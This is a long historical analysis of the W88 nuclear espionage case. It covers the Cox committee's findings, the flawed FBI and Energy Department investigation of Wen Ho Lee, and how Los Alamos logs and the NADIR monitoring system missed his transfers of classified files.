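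### What the Cox committee made public

The House created Cox's committee in June 1998 to investigate technology transfers, chiefly through satellite launches. Its staff learned of the W88 loss only in mid-October, and the committee heard testimony on just two days, 12 November and 16 December, before approving its report on 30 December. According to the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, the committee's evidence on nuclear espionage was much thinner than its evidence on the satellite companies. John Spratt, a Democratic member, said the committee had relied on a few witnesses and had not checked their testimony with experts at the weapons laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* quotes his warning that some statements in the report "will not bear scrutiny".

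The public version of the House Select Committee's *Cox Report* appeared on 25 May 1999, after months of negotiation with the Clinton administration over what to cut. In the preface, the committee's members complained that the cuts had removed important facts and some of their explicit findings. The report gave the walk-in only a few short paragraphs and a boxed definition of the term. In those paragraphs, the committee revealed that the CIA had received an official Chinese document marked "Secret", with "design information" on the W88 and "technical information" on other American warheads.

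Spratt gave the intelligence agencies' best estimate of what China had obtained between 1984 and 1988. This included design information on the W88 warhead. The information on four other warheads, the W62, W76, W78 and W87, was classified but did not amount to design information. It covered the ratio of weight to yield and the re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere.

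Official accounts disagree on how many warheads the document described. The Cox committee's chapter mentions the W88 and five others, while the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found descriptions of seven. The committee also said that China had stolen information on seven warheads in all, but its seven included the W70, whose design it traced to the earlier theft at Livermore, and left out the W80, which Specter put on the chart. Five days after the report came out, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said on television that China had certainly stolen information on the W88 and one other warhead, but that "the jury is still out" on the full extent of the damage.

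### What such a document can prove

If a foreign document contains a secret American figure, the foreign state probably obtained it from a secret source. The main alternatives are that its scientists guessed the figure, calculated it or found it in print. Guessing quickly becomes implausible as the number of correct figures grows. For example, if someone had a one in ten chance of guessing each of five secret figures, the chance of getting all five right would be one in 100,000. The odds are much better if published estimates are already close to the truth, or if an engineer who knows one figure can work out another.

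Warhead designers from the American laboratories assessed the W88 information in the summer of 1995. They did not think it was public, according to *The Predicate*, a chapter of a later Justice Department review. That makes a leak by far the most likely explanation for the W88 figures. The public evidence is weaker for the other warheads, as Richardson's caution suggests.

The document was dated 1988. If that date was right, the United States took at least seven years to notice that China had the W88 facts. The Americans could check the document's figures against their own files, but not its date, so the CIA knew for certain only that China had the facts by 1995, when the document arrived.

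The document could not show who had supplied the facts. According to *The Predicate*, the W88 information was thought to have circulated widely within the American weapons complex. The source could have been an employee of the Energy Department, the Defense Department or a contractor, at any of many sites across the country.

The mix of warheads might have helped narrow the search. Los Alamos designed the W88 and Livermore designed the W87, so one possible source was an office that handled warheads from both, perhaps to fit them to missiles. Alternatively, Chinese staff may have compiled the chart from several leaks and some reference books. Investigators could have asked who had access to all the secret facts in the chart. But the Energy Department and the FBI concentrated on the W88, and by 3 January 1999 neither had begun to investigate the loss of information about the other five warheads.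 The FBI's field office in New Mexico did not receive the document until 1999.

The chart also could not show that China had used the information. Weapons planners collect facts about a rival's weapons to see how far behind they are, and the designers may never see those facts or may not find them useful. The walk-in's information confirmed only that China had American secrets, although the Cox committee wrote that it "definitely confirmed" the suspicions raised by the nuclear tests.

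### A messenger under Chinese control

By mid-1996 the CIA had determined that the walk-in was secretly working under the direction of Chinese intelligence, according to the committee's overview in Arms Control Today. The committee did not publish the CIA's reasons. It was also inconsistent about how firm the conclusion was, writing "determined" in the main text of its chapter but only "suspected" in the box beside it.

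The FBI had opened a full investigation of the W88 loss on 30 May 1996. It halted the investigation on 31 July, after learning of the CIA's conclusion, and resumed it on 20 August. Specter found even this short halt surprising. He argued that no matter who had sent the document, it contained important classified information that had somehow reached a foreign power.

Specter was right about the loss. An intelligence service worries about a messenger's loyalty mostly because it cannot check the message, but here the Americans could compare the figures with their own originals. Barring a lucky guess, even a Chinese officer trying to deceive the CIA could not have written down a secret American figure correctly without first obtaining it.

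The CIA's conclusion that Chinese intelligence had supplied the papers even strengthened part of the case, because China could not have supplied the figures without having them. If the walk-in had been working for a third country, that country's spies might have stolen the figures, and China might never have seen them.

But the same conclusion gave the Americans less reason to trust anything in the document that they could not check, including its date, its origin in a ministry and its purpose as a plan. An intelligence service preparing a paper for its rival could put a false date on it and still include true figures, so the accuracy of the chart is no evidence for the date. If the 1988 date was false, investigators who relied on it would have looked for people with access to the W88 facts before then, and might have missed someone who leaked them in 1992.

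The sender could also choose what to include. China might have had only what was in the chart, or far more, such as drawings. Even if accurate, the document was therefore a poor basis for estimating the size of the loss.

In August 1996, the FBI had good reason to reconsider what it had inferred from the document about when the secrets leaked, but no good reason to doubt that they had leaked. Twenty days was not a long time to spend reconsidering this. Specter also found that the FBI did not pursue the case with particular vigour for the rest of the year, even after the restart, and this complaint may have mattered more.

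American agencies kept using the walk-in's papers after the CIA decided that China was behind them. In 2000 their review of the 13,000 pages shifted the investigation towards missile secrets and the Defense Department. Using the papers was reasonable wherever the agencies could compare them with secret American records, as they had with the W88 figures.

### Why China might have sent it

If Chinese intelligence did send the document, it revealed to the United States that Chinese espionage had succeeded. The Cox committee noted speculation about the motive but endorsed no explanation. The Congressional Research Service collected several explanations from newspapers of May 1999, but none is established. According to the encyclopedia article *Cox Report*, which cites Zhang's 2025 history, the walk-in's intentions have never been explained.

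One theory is that China wanted its nuclear weapons to look more formidable, so that the United States would hesitate to intervene in a crisis in the region. The timing fits, since China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in July 1995. China also advertised its weapons in July 1999, when its government denied the Cox committee's charges of theft but confirmed in the same statement that China had the neutron bomb.

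Still, a chart of American warheads would have been an odd way to impress Americans with Chinese ones, because it showed what China hoped to match rather than what it had built. If the message was meant for the president, it was also slow to reach him. The White House told the committee that President Clinton was not briefed on the laboratories' counterintelligence failures until early 1998.

China may instead have wanted the CIA to trust the walk-in, perhaps so that he could pass it false information later. The months of deliveries fit this theory. China would have had to include real secrets to make him credible, but it would have lost fairly little by doing so, because the Americans already knew the facts about their own warheads. It would have revealed only that it had those facts and perhaps a clue to its source, which would have mattered less if that source was no longer active. But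 the committee's public account mentions no false information from the walk-in.

Other theories are that China hoped to set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or to make Americans so suspicious of Chinese students that the students would return home. A spy hunt did follow, and the Congressional Research Service lists 53 congressional hearings on the affair, but this is weak evidence that China planned it. The public uproar began almost four years after the walk-in's approach and grew out of a House inquiry set up mainly because of satellite launches, which Chinese officers could hardly have counted on in 1995.

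China may simply have blundered. Air & Space Forces Magazine said that showing the Americans the document might turn out to have been a "colossal misjudgment", because it had angered many members of Congress. In that case, China sent the chart deliberately but misjudged the reaction. Alternatively, Chinese intelligence may not have noticed what it was sending. The W88 facts took up a small part of 13,000 pages, most of which had nothing to do with American warheads, as far as the public accounts show. An officer choosing papers for the CIA might not have known which American figures were still secret. This would explain why China gave away something so awkward, but there is no direct evidence for it.

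Two further theories contradict the CIA's conclusion. One is that a rival of China planted the documents in Taiwan. Little apart from the location supports this, and the rival would have needed its own secret information about the W88.

The walk-in may instead have been selling the papers for personal gain. The walk-in approached both the CIA and Taiwan, as a seller looking for buyers might, and Pincus and Loeb still called the source a defector in 2000, four years after the CIA had decided otherwise. But Chinese intelligence could have told its agent to approach both, since an apparent seller would attract less suspicion than someone who gave secrets away.

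## The W88 investigation: how one suspect displaced the rest

The walk-in's document showed that China had secret information about the W88, but not who had supplied it. From 1995 the Energy Department and the FBI tried to find out, under the code name Kindred Spirit. The information could have leaked from many places, yet within a year the FBI was investigating only a married couple at Los Alamos. Wen Ho Lee, an American born in Taiwan, worked on computer codes for weapon design, and his wife, Sylvia, was a secretary at the laboratory.

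Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, later led a review of the case for the Attorney General. The FBI received the resulting report in May 2000. It was nearly 800 pages long, according to *Statement of Assistant Director John E. Collingwood* (Collingwood, 2000). The government has since released much of it, with many names and passages blacked out.

### Nine bullet points

In the summer of 1995 Notra Trulock, the Energy Department's head of intelligence, assembled a panel to judge whether China had obtained American warhead secrets. Some members were scientists who had designed and tested dozens of warheads, and others were intelligence analysts. The analysts from Trulock's office sat away from the table and never spoke. At the fourth and last meeting, on 7 September, the designers argued over individual words before settling on nine bullet points, only two of which drew dissent. According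 to *The Predicate*, one chapter of Bellows's review, they agreed that China had obtained some secret American information, but they also thought that Chinese scientists might have made their advances by themselves.

The department sent the bullet points to the CIA but never to the FBI. On 31 October Trulock's office briefed the FBI on what it presented as the panel's findings. It did not bring the bullet points or any of the designers, who did not know that the FBI was interested. The FBI came away believing that the loss was much larger than the panel had found. The censors removed both descriptions of the loss, so the size of the difference is still secret.

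An investigation's predicate is the set of facts that justify it and define what it is looking for. The W88 predicate exaggerated how much of the design had leaked. This made the search too narrow, because far fewer people had seen a large part of the design than had seen a few facts about it. The panel itself had overlooked some possible sources because it took 1984 as the earliest date for the leak. Investigators later found widely circulated papers from before 1984 that contained the same information.

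### Crossing the lists

The department looked for the source using a method called matrix analysis. Investigators list the people who meet each known condition of a leak, then look for names that appear on every list. *The Draft FISA Application*, by the Attorney General's Review Team, gives the example of a document that somebody leaked in Moscow on a known date. Investigators could compare a list of everyone with access to it against records of who was in Moscow that day. The method had helped to successfully prosecute Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, and Earl Pitts, an FBI agent, who both spied for Moscow.

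A matrix can find a spy only if he is on the lists. Thompson and Lieberman (1999), in *Department of Energy, FBI, and Department of Justice Handling of the Espionage*, a statement by the two leading members of a Senate committee, describe the three lists that the department wanted for Los Alamos:

- people with access to the W88 information
- people who had travelled to China between 1984 and 1988
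- people who had been in contact with Chinese scientists visiting the laboratory

Los Alamos's records were too poor to list everyone who had been in contact with visitors, so the investigators relied mainly on access and travel. They could easily have missed someone who passed the information to a visitor and never went to China. They also assumed that anyone with the right clearance and a job in the right division had seen W88 information, which was not always true.

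In its October briefing, the department had named four places to examine: Los Alamos, Livermore, its own headquarters and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. It searched records only for Los Alamos and Livermore. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, the review's chapter on this stage, counts just four trips in eight months. The department had a single investigator, and an FBI agent helped him for about five weeks.

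To keep the inquiry secret, the two men interviewed only three people besides the laboratories' counterintelligence officers. One of the three, at Los Alamos, told them that many people have access to a warhead's design during the five or six years of development and testing. This remark does not appear in any known draft of their report.

Investigators ruled out Livermore because of a misunderstanding. They had misinformed a scientist there about what had leaked, and he thought he was answering a different question when he gave a date of March 1990, which fell after the period under investigation. The search for documents at Livermore had covered only one vault, though the laboratory's vaults may have held more than 100,000 documents about the weapon and other matters.

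### Five versions of a report

Investigators found that seventy Los Alamos employees had travelled to China, and that a smaller group of them also seemed to have had access to the W88. Lee was in the smaller group, but he had come to the department's attention long before. His name was in a handwritten note from June 1995, along with several others. A month later, somebody at Livermore told the department's investigator that Lee had been in contact with the subject of an earlier spy investigation.

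Bellows and his colleagues thought Lee deserved investigation. He had twice visited the institute that designs China's nuclear weapons, and his wife, Sylvia, had made herself the regular host of Chinese delegations. But they pointed out that others had also worked on the W88 and travelled to China.

The FBI agent on loan to the department saw this too. He expected a full investigation to follow, and by 4 March 1996 he had written a plan for it. Among other things, he wanted to know when and where the leaked information had been available in the United States, when China had obtained it, who had access to it, and who had the opportunity and a motive to pass it on. He proposed further work at six places, including Sandia and Pantex. The FBI then gave him another assignment.

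Bellows's team found five versions of the inquiry's report. In a draft of 22 March, the investigators named the Lees and a third person as suspects, but said they were ruling nobody out and still had to check records elsewhere. On 5 April the department's investigator wrote that it was too early to conclude that the Lees were guilty. He became more confident after his trip to Livermore, and on 2 May he called Lee the "most logical suspect". He then signed an 89-page report marked "Pending". He described Lee there as the only person identified who had opportunity, motive and legitimate access, but he still listed the third suspect and warned that the work was unfinished.

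The FBI received a different version on 28 May, 41 pages long with four attachments and marked "Closed". The FBI agent's name was on the cover, but he had never seen this version. Somebody in the department's intelligence office had removed his plan and the call for checks at other sites. The third suspect was also missing, although nobody had investigated that person any further. Officials later learned that the third suspect had never accepted the necessary clearance and so had not had access.

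According to the Bellows report, the inquiry should have identified several suspects instead of only the Lees.

### How much a short list proves

Being on such a list is weaker evidence of guilt than it may seem. In a hypothetical case, investigators think there is a 50 per cent chance that a leak came from one laboratory. Ten people there fit the profile equally well, so each has a 5 per cent chance of being the source. The investigators then learn that one of them has an unreported foreign contact, which is four times as likely for a guilty person as for an innocent one. The odds against that person being the source fall by a factor of four, from 19:1 to 4.75:1, so the probability of guilt rises to about 17 per cent.

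The answer changes a great deal if the investigators wrongly treat the laboratory as certain:

| What the investigators know | Laboratory 50% likely | Laboratory treated as certain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal suspects | 5% | 10% |
| One has the trait | 17% | 31% |
| They also clear the other nine | 29% | 100% |

Even after clearing the other nine suspects, investigators should still think the remaining one is probably innocent if they accept that the leak may have come from another site. If they have already ruled out every other site, they will think they have proved his guilt.

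Lee's record contained more than one suspicious item, so these numbers do not measure the strength of the case against him. But the department and the FBI made the same kind of mistake when they stopped considering other sites.

### Two agencies waiting for each other

The FBI could have taken over the case in 1995. The Energy Department told the bureau about the suspected loss three times between July and October, but the FBI chose to wait for the results of the department's inquiry. It even closed a separate preliminary inquiry into Lee to avoid interfering.

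The department's investigator expected the FBI to do the real work. He saw the inquiry as a way to drag the bureau into the case, and later complained that people made too much of it. "It was just a stupid Administrative Inquiry," he told Bellows's team. The FBI instead treated his preliminary work as finished, and the edited report encouraged this.

On 30 May 1996, two days after receiving the report, the FBI opened a full investigation of only the Lees. Its Albuquerque office assigned one agent, who also had other duties. His successor had to help with drug surveillance and bank robbery cases, according to the Attorney General's Review Team's *Overview of the FBI's Handling of the Wen Ho Lee Investigation*. Headquarters sent two more agents for the case, but the office used both for other work. For much of the time, the case was the lowest priority in the office's foreign intelligence programme,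 which was the office's fourth-lowest priority, according to the team's *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*.

The FBI already had information that should have made it doubt the basis for its investigation. In October 1995 one of its agents reported, at second hand, that the leak could not be limited to any particular laboratory. In September 1996 a weapons scientist told agents that the Navy and contractors had also held the plans. The CIA's September 1997 assessment for the White House described the walk-in's document accurately, contradicting what the FBI believed. The FBI officials handling the case missed the contradiction, and their appendix to the same paper repeated the department's mistaken account as fact.

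### The refusal of a warrant

In June 1997 the FBI asked for authority to put the Lees under electronic surveillance. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it had to show a special court probable cause to believe that they were agents of a foreign power. The Justice Department lawyers who prepared such applications rarely turned the FBI down, and one of them drafted the Lee application over the Independence Day holiday.

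On 12 August the lawyers told the FBI that the evidence was insufficient because it did not connect the Lees closely enough with the W88 and much of it was old. They also objected that the FBI had not ruled out the other people on the department's list, all of whom had travelled to China for conferences and two of whom were also ethnic Chinese.

Allan Kornblum, who ran the meeting, later told the Senate that the failure to investigate the other suspects was the "principal flaw". He could not tell whether the incidents in Lee's record were unusual without knowing whether the others had similar ones. FBI officials told Senate staff in 1999 that the inquiry had reviewed the others' files and found nothing comparable, but apparently nobody had told Kornblum.

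The FBI made an unprecedented appeal. On 20 August John Lewis, the head of its national security division, raised the refusal with Attorney General Janet Reno. Daniel Seikaly, an official who had never worked on such an application, then reviewed it. According to Thompson and Lieberman, he discussed it with Kornblum but apparently not with the FBI, and he agreed with the refusal.

The lawyers had suggested that the FBI investigate the other suspects and come back. In December 1997 FBI headquarters told the Albuquerque office to open preliminary inquiries into people named in the department's report. The office ignored the instruction, and headquarters did not insist until March 1999.

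Two years later, Reno thought the lawyers had been right to refuse, but FBI director Louis Freeh disagreed. Based on the evidence known in 1997, Bellows and his colleagues agreed with Freeh. They thought Kornblum had been much too strict in looking for suspicious activity within the past six months, since a spy may be inactive for years. But they also concluded that the application "could never be submitted to any court" given what investigators had since learned, because it repeated the department's false account of the loss.

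Part of the disagreement was about how likely guilt had to be for a warrant. Larry Parkinson, the FBI's general counsel, told the Senate that probable cause meant "more probable than not". Yet he asked Bellows's team why the FBI could not seek warrants against two or four people who all fitted the profile. If one of four equally likely suspects is guilty, the probability of guilt for each is only 25 per cent. The Attorney General's Review Team cited a Supreme Court standard of "fair probability", which is easier to meet. Even under that standard, the FBI would have needed to be fairly sure that the guilty person was among the four.

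Lee's transfers of secret computer files, which the FBI did not discover until March 1999, would probably have settled the matter.

### The mistake comes to light

Will Lueckenhoff, a new senior official in the Albuquerque office, began to question the department's report in late 1998. He called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be three hundred suspects. On 22 January 1999 the office set out its doubts in a message to headquarters. It wrote the message in a hurry, partly because it wrongly believed that Lee had passed a lie-detector test in December. The test had no bearing on whether the inquiry had examined enough sites.

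In March, agents visited Sandia and by chance spoke to a member of the original panel. The FBI only then began to understand that it had the predicate wrong, three and a half years after the designers had written their bullet points. *The Predicate* says the FBI had been investigating "the wrong crime".

In June 1999 Neil Gallagher, then head of the FBI's national security division, nevertheless told the Senate that he had full confidence in the department's inquiry. He corrected his testimony in a letter that November. According to *FBI Official's Congressional Testimony Was Inaccurate*, a report by Congress's auditors, his staff had put the January message in his briefing book before he testified.

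### The charge of ethnic bias

Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, publicly accused the investigators of singling Lee out because he was Chinese American. Vrooman testified that every discussion of Lee's motive "came down to ethnicity", a statement Senator Charles Grassley quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Continuation of Oversight of the Wen Ho Lee Case* (2001). Grassley had not heard those discussions, but he had found no convincing account of a motive in the documents.

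The strongest written evidence for the charge is the department's first investigative plan, from June 1995. The plan proposed to begin by identifying American citizens "of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the design. It called this a logical starting point because intelligence agencies believed that China preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese.

Bellows and his colleagues rejected the charge, writing that the inquiry had many serious problems but that "racism was not among them." They found that nobody had carried out this part of the plan, and that the investigators had selected files by access, travel and contact with visitors, without separating out Chinese Americans. Lee's name had come up repeatedly because of his earlier contacts and the FBI's existing inquiry into him. The final report listed twenty people at Livermore, nine of them born in the United States and eight in China, Taiwan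 or Hong Kong.

This is good evidence that the investigators did not compile their lists by ancestry. It is weaker evidence about why they chose Lee from the list, because the inquiry had dismissed all the Livermore names, and the published review leaves out the birthplaces of those at Los Alamos. The inquiry's report speculated that Lee wanted to improve his standing with senior Chinese officials, which is a motive other than ethnicity, but anyone who gave China secrets could expect to gain favour there.

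### Starting again

When the FBI received Bellows's review, Collingwood issued a statement crediting the bureau's persistence for Lee's indictment, which concerned the computer files, not the W88 leak. The FBI later conceded that it should have investigated the differences between the technical assessments, and it adopted Bellows's recommendations.

The FBI had also widened the search. It announced a task force to look into possible thefts from American nuclear laboratories in general, led by Stephen Dillard, who had been one of the officials handling the case at headquarters in 1997. The agents interviewed the original panel and looked for every document that contained the leaked facts, as the Energy Department's investigator had planned in June 1995. They found copies throughout the Energy Department, the Defense Department and their contractors.

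By then the publicity had alerted anyone who might have been involved. The reviewers expected the new work to show which papers could have been the source, but were less sure that it would identify a person. More than thirty years after the walk-in handed over the document, the American government has not publicly identified anyone as the source of the W88 information.

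## Wen Ho Lee's file transfers: in the logs for six years

The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee over the W88 for almost three years before its agents looked at his computer files. In March 1999 they found that he had copied a large collection of secret weapon design programs onto a network connected to the Internet, and from there onto portable tapes. Nobody has shown that this had anything to do with the W88 leak. If the walk-in's document dated from 1988, the copying cannot have been its source, because the earliest known transfers date from 1993. Unlike Gouzenko's papers or the Soviet telegrams, the evidence of the copying had been in the laboratory's own records from the start, because its computers logged the transfers as Lee made them.

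### Moving a file from red to green

Los Alamos kept classified work on a secure network and everything else on an open one, and Lee had a workstation for each in his office. Neither workstation had a hard drive. He stored his files on central machines, which kept a record of what he did with them.

The two networks shared a central file store until the laboratory separated them in the mid-1990s. The store's software labelled classified files "red" and unclassified ones "green". A scientist might have a good reason to change a file from red to green, for example if he had kept an unclassified program on the secure side. According to the Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report on the Handling of the Los Alamos National Laboratory Investigation* (2000), he had to use Machine C, a computer dedicated to this task. Machine C rejected any file with a classified marking in its header, but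 it did not check the file's contents, and users could change the header first.

Lee removed the classified markings from files on the secure side, moved the files to the open side and bundled them into archives, each able to hold thousands of files. Prosecutors counted 19 archives from 1993 and 1994, containing about 806 megabytes of data. The archives included programs for simulating nuclear explosions, the data those programs needed and files describing particular weapons. Lee copied 17 of the archives onto nine tapes. In 1997 he made a tenth tape directly from the secure network, with a current design program on it.

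*Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight, 2001) puts the total at more than 400,000 pages. It adds that Lee was able to make the tenth tape because laboratory staff had fitted a tape drive to his secure computer in the mid-1990s.

Until early 1999, the archives stayed on the open network, where anyone with Lee's identity number and password could have downloaded them from anywhere in the world.

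### What NADIR looked for

Since 1990 Los Alamos had been running the Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Reporter (NADIR), an automatic system for spotting misuse of its networks. The 1992 paper *NADIR*, by the system's designers Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, explains that security staff had previously read the logs by hand and could only sample them. The file store alone usually produced more than 30 megabytes of log entries a week.

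NADIR condensed each week's entries into a profile of every user, with 147 items such as the number of failed logons, night-time sessions and files moved to the open side. It then tested the profiles against rules that the designers had drawn from security policy, interviews with auditors and statistics on ordinary use. Each rule that matched added points to the user's score, with more points for more serious matters. One rule added points when an established user had far more failed logons than average. The auditors received a list of the highest scorers and decided whom to question. The exact thresholds were secret.

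The designers had anticipated behavior like Lee's. They listed unusually heavy copying and moving many files into the open partition as signs that someone might be planning to disclose secrets. They also collected the records of a computer they called the Security Assurance Machine, which handled all moves into the open partition and was apparently Machine C. In 1992 it recorded only about 200 events a week, few enough for one person to read.

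NADIR detected some misuse, such as people trying to log on with somebody else's user number, but most of the people it flagged were not deliberately breaking the rules. Hochberg and colleagues accepted this high rate of false alarms as long as the list was short enough to review quickly. They also reported that in more than two years they had not learned of any misuse that NADIR had missed. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledged, they had no independent way of finding such cases. NADIR had also detected break-ins staged by security officers. That was a better test, but it did not cover cases like Lee's, because he was an authorised user handling files he was allowed to read.

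Official accounts probably credit NADIR with more than it could do in 1993. The Review Team and Specter both describe a system that compared each user with his own past behaviour, but in 1992 the designers still listed learning each user's normal behaviour among their future plans. *A Progress Report on UNICOS Misuse Detection at Los Alamos* (Thompson, Jackson and colleagues, 1995) mentions comparison with "historical profiles" but still lists such learning as a future goal. The difference matters because a system that compares everybody with the average will tend to flag the same heavy users repeatedly, and auditors may get used to ignoring them.

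By 1995 NADIR monitored eight systems on networks with more than 9,000 users. Investigators read its reports daily, and it was designed to detect misuse on the laboratory's Cray supercomputers within an hour. By then Lee had made all but one of his tapes.

### One investigator and 180 names a week

In August 1993 NADIR flagged Lee for moving a large number of files. The investigator who handled its reports did not ask Lee why. The laboratory was preparing to split the file store in two, so many scientists were moving files, and the computing staff assumed this explained his transfers. The investigator told the FBI that such reports were common. NADIR produced thousands a year, and the investigator was the only person assigned to follow them up.

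The Energy Department later told the Senate that an average of 180 users a week exceeded NADIR's thresholds. One investigator working a 40-hour week could have spent about 13 minutes on each. If the flags had been spread at random across 9,000 users, each user would have had a 2 per cent chance of being flagged in a given week, and about a 65 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in a year. In practice the same people were probably flagged repeatedly, but flags were clearly too common for one to mean much by itself.

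The file store's logs recorded the names of the files, but nobody showed a list of them to the laboratory's weapon scientists. According to the Attorney General's Review Team, the scientists would have known from the names alone that the files were classified.

The Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight suggested a simpler check, comparing NADIR's list with the names of people already under investigation. This would not have picked out Lee in August 1993, when the FBI had no open case on him, but it might have from April 1994. Nobody can tell, because NADIR's records for 1994 are missing. The subcommittee assumed that NADIR kept flagging him that year, which is plausible because he was still moving files. But the missing records might equally have shown only another report that the investigator had no time to read.

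### Nobody looks at the computer

The FBI opened a preliminary inquiry into Lee on 20 April 1994, partly because he had reportedly helped Chinese scientists with computer codes. By then he had been moving files to the open network for several months, and he continued for more than a month afterward. Agents did not examine his computer, although the allegation was about software. The Attorney General's Review Team thought agents might have caught him in the act if they had examined it.

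On 19 April 1995 Lee signed two forms setting out the rules for using the networks in X Division, the weapon design division where he worked. The forms stated that the laboratory monitored and recorded activity on these systems, and that anyone who used them consented to this. X Division kept the forms in a binder.

The FBI's Albuquerque office asked headquarters in November 1996 whether it could search Lee's computer. The question went to a lawyer in the bureau's national security law unit, who consulted his supervisor, Marion Bowman. The answer lost a condition each time somebody passed it on:

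| Advice | When the FBI would need a court order |
|---|---|
| Bowman to the lawyer, as Bowman remembered it | Unless the computer displayed a warning banner or Lee had signed a waiver |
| The lawyer to an agent at headquarters | Unless the computer displayed a banner |
| The headquarters agent to Albuquerque | Always |

The lawyer remembered Bowman mentioning only banners, so the waiver may have been omitted even earlier. Nobody in the law unit asked whether Lee had signed anything. Terry Craig, the counterintelligence official the FBI had asked for access to the computer, did not learn of the forms until 1999.

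By November 1996 the laboratory displayed a banner warning of monitoring whenever users logged on to either network. But the discussion had shifted from searching Lee's files to reading his e-mail, and the e-mail program, an ordinary commercial one, had no banner. A laboratory official opened the program to show an FBI agent that no warning appeared. The official also gave the agent three documents on monitoring, one of which stated that the government could inspect any user's files without notice. The agent, who described himself as computer illiterate, had promised to send the documents to headquarters, but he "got distracted" and they stayed in Albuquerque.

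The Attorney General's Review Team argued that the FBI could have obtained the logs even without a banner or a signed form. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that telephone users cannot expect the numbers they dial to remain private, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. By the same reasoning, Lee could not expect his commands to remain private, because he gave them to the laboratory's central machines. No court ruled on this argument in his case, but the FBI had already obtained a similar record, the log of people entering and leaving X Division, just by asking the laboratory.

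A search in November 1996 would have found most of what the FBI discovered in 1999, according to the agent who later ran the case. Nine of the ten tapes already existed by then, but a search could have prevented the tenth and led to the archives being taken off the open network more than two years earlier. Agents would also have had a better chance of finding the other nine tapes.

Agents again came close to finding the file transfers in 1997, when they were drafting the application to put Lee under surveillance. One of them added his office computer to the list of targets, but somebody crossed it out, and the Review Team could not find out why. On 6 May, less than a month after Lee made the tenth tape, an agent and a laboratory official discussed whether he knew enough about computers to download information from a mainframe onto a disk.

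In the spring of 1998 an agent who had worked on computer crime raised the matter again. She knew of cases in which employees had no right to privacy on their employers' machines, so the advice from headquarters "did not sit right" with her. She hinted to a laboratory official that the Energy Department could itself search the computer. He declined because he believed that a presidential order left such investigations to the FBI. The Review Team disagreed with this reading of the order and thought the department could have searched the computer as an employer investigating workplace misconduct.

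### Two polygraphs and six days of deletions

On 23 December 1998 Wackenhut, a security company working for the Energy Department, gave Lee a lie-detector test. FBI records and an agent's sworn testimony suggest that department officials wanted to settle the case before the Cox committee's report appeared. The FBI was told on the day of the test that Lee had passed, and it came close to dropping the case.

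The FBI's Albuquerque office did not get the charts until 22 January. The bureau's own experts then concluded that Lee had failed, or that the result was at best inconclusive. By then the department's quality reviewers had also decided that he should be questioned again. The department disputed the FBI's account of who had told whom and when, and as late as 16 March the energy secretary said on television that Lee had passed the first test. On 10 February the FBI gave Lee a second test, with questions about the W88 and passing on computer codes, and told him he had failed.

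Two sets of examiners read the same polygraph charts very differently, which is a good reason not to rely on either reading. A polygraph also could not show what was on the laboratory's computers. Anyone with access to the file store could have checked that the same afternoon, but the first result was harmful because it made such a check seem unnecessary. Lee later told investigators that the missing tapes were still in his office on the day of the December test.

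The FBI interviewed Lee on 17 January 1999. Three days later he began deleting the archives from the open network, and Specter lists further deletions on 9, 10, 11, 12 and 17 February. Lee made some of the 10 February deletions within two hours of hearing that he had failed the second polygraph. He did not know that the system kept deleted files in the directory for a while, and on 22 January he asked the computer help desk why they were not going away. On 16 February he asked how to replace a file in an archive on tape. The help desk recorded both questions. Because he had moved to another division in December and lost access to his old tape drive, he asked two colleagues if he could use theirs to delete classified data from two tapes.

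The FBI waited nearly three weeks after the second polygraph before asking Lee for permission to search his office and computer. He agreed, and agents searched both on 5 March. In a notebook in his office, they found a printed sheet listing file names from the open network, and the laboratory scientists helping them recognised the names of secret programs. Lee had already deleted the files, but the scientists rebuilt the directory from the laboratory's backup tapes. Robert Messemer, who later led the investigation, testified that the FBI had come "within literally days" of losing the material for good.

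The laboratory dismissed Lee on 8 March. The FBI did not get a warrant to search his home until 9 April, partly because officials could not agree whether to treat the case as a criminal matter or an intelligence one.

### What the logs could and could not prove

Once investigators knew which files to look for, the logs were very good evidence. They showed which commands were run from Lee's account, on which files and when, including those that changed each file from red to green. These changes had to be made deliberately, so an accidental transfer was very unlikely. Compiling the full record for the court took some months, but the laboratory estimated that a simpler list of one person's transfers would have taken between a week and two months.

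The logs did not record where a tape went after it left the machine. The FBI recovered three of the ten tapes, and Lee had erased classified material from some of those. The FBI never found the other seven, including the one from 1997. Lee said he had thrown them away.

The logs of remote access were also incomplete. In March 1998, shortly before a trip to Taiwan, Lee asked the help desk how to reach his files from overseas. From Taiwan, he opened the directory that held the archives and copied two unclassified files from one of them. The FBI could not determine from the available logs whether he, or somebody else using his password, had also copied classified files. Nobody has shown that any of the material reached a foreign government, but because the records have gaps like this, the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance.

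The Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight pointed to more than 300 foreign attacks on the Energy Department's unclassified computers between October 1997 and June 1998, but that figure covers the whole department, and nobody has connected any of the attacks with Lee's directory. The subcommittee conceded that the government might never learn why Lee made the copies. His deletions show that he wanted to hide them, but an employee who had only broken the rules would also have had reason to hide them.

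### How secret were the files?

In December 1999, the government asked a judge to hold Lee without bail. Stephen Younger, who ran nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified for the government that in the wrong hands the files could "change the global strategic balance". He said the programs incorporated the results of about a thousand American nuclear tests. Richard Krajcik, the deputy head of X Division and another government witness, called the files the "crown jewels" of the weapons programme and said that only Los Alamos and Livermore had such a collection. The judge kept Lee in jail, where he spent about nine months, mostly in solitary confinement.

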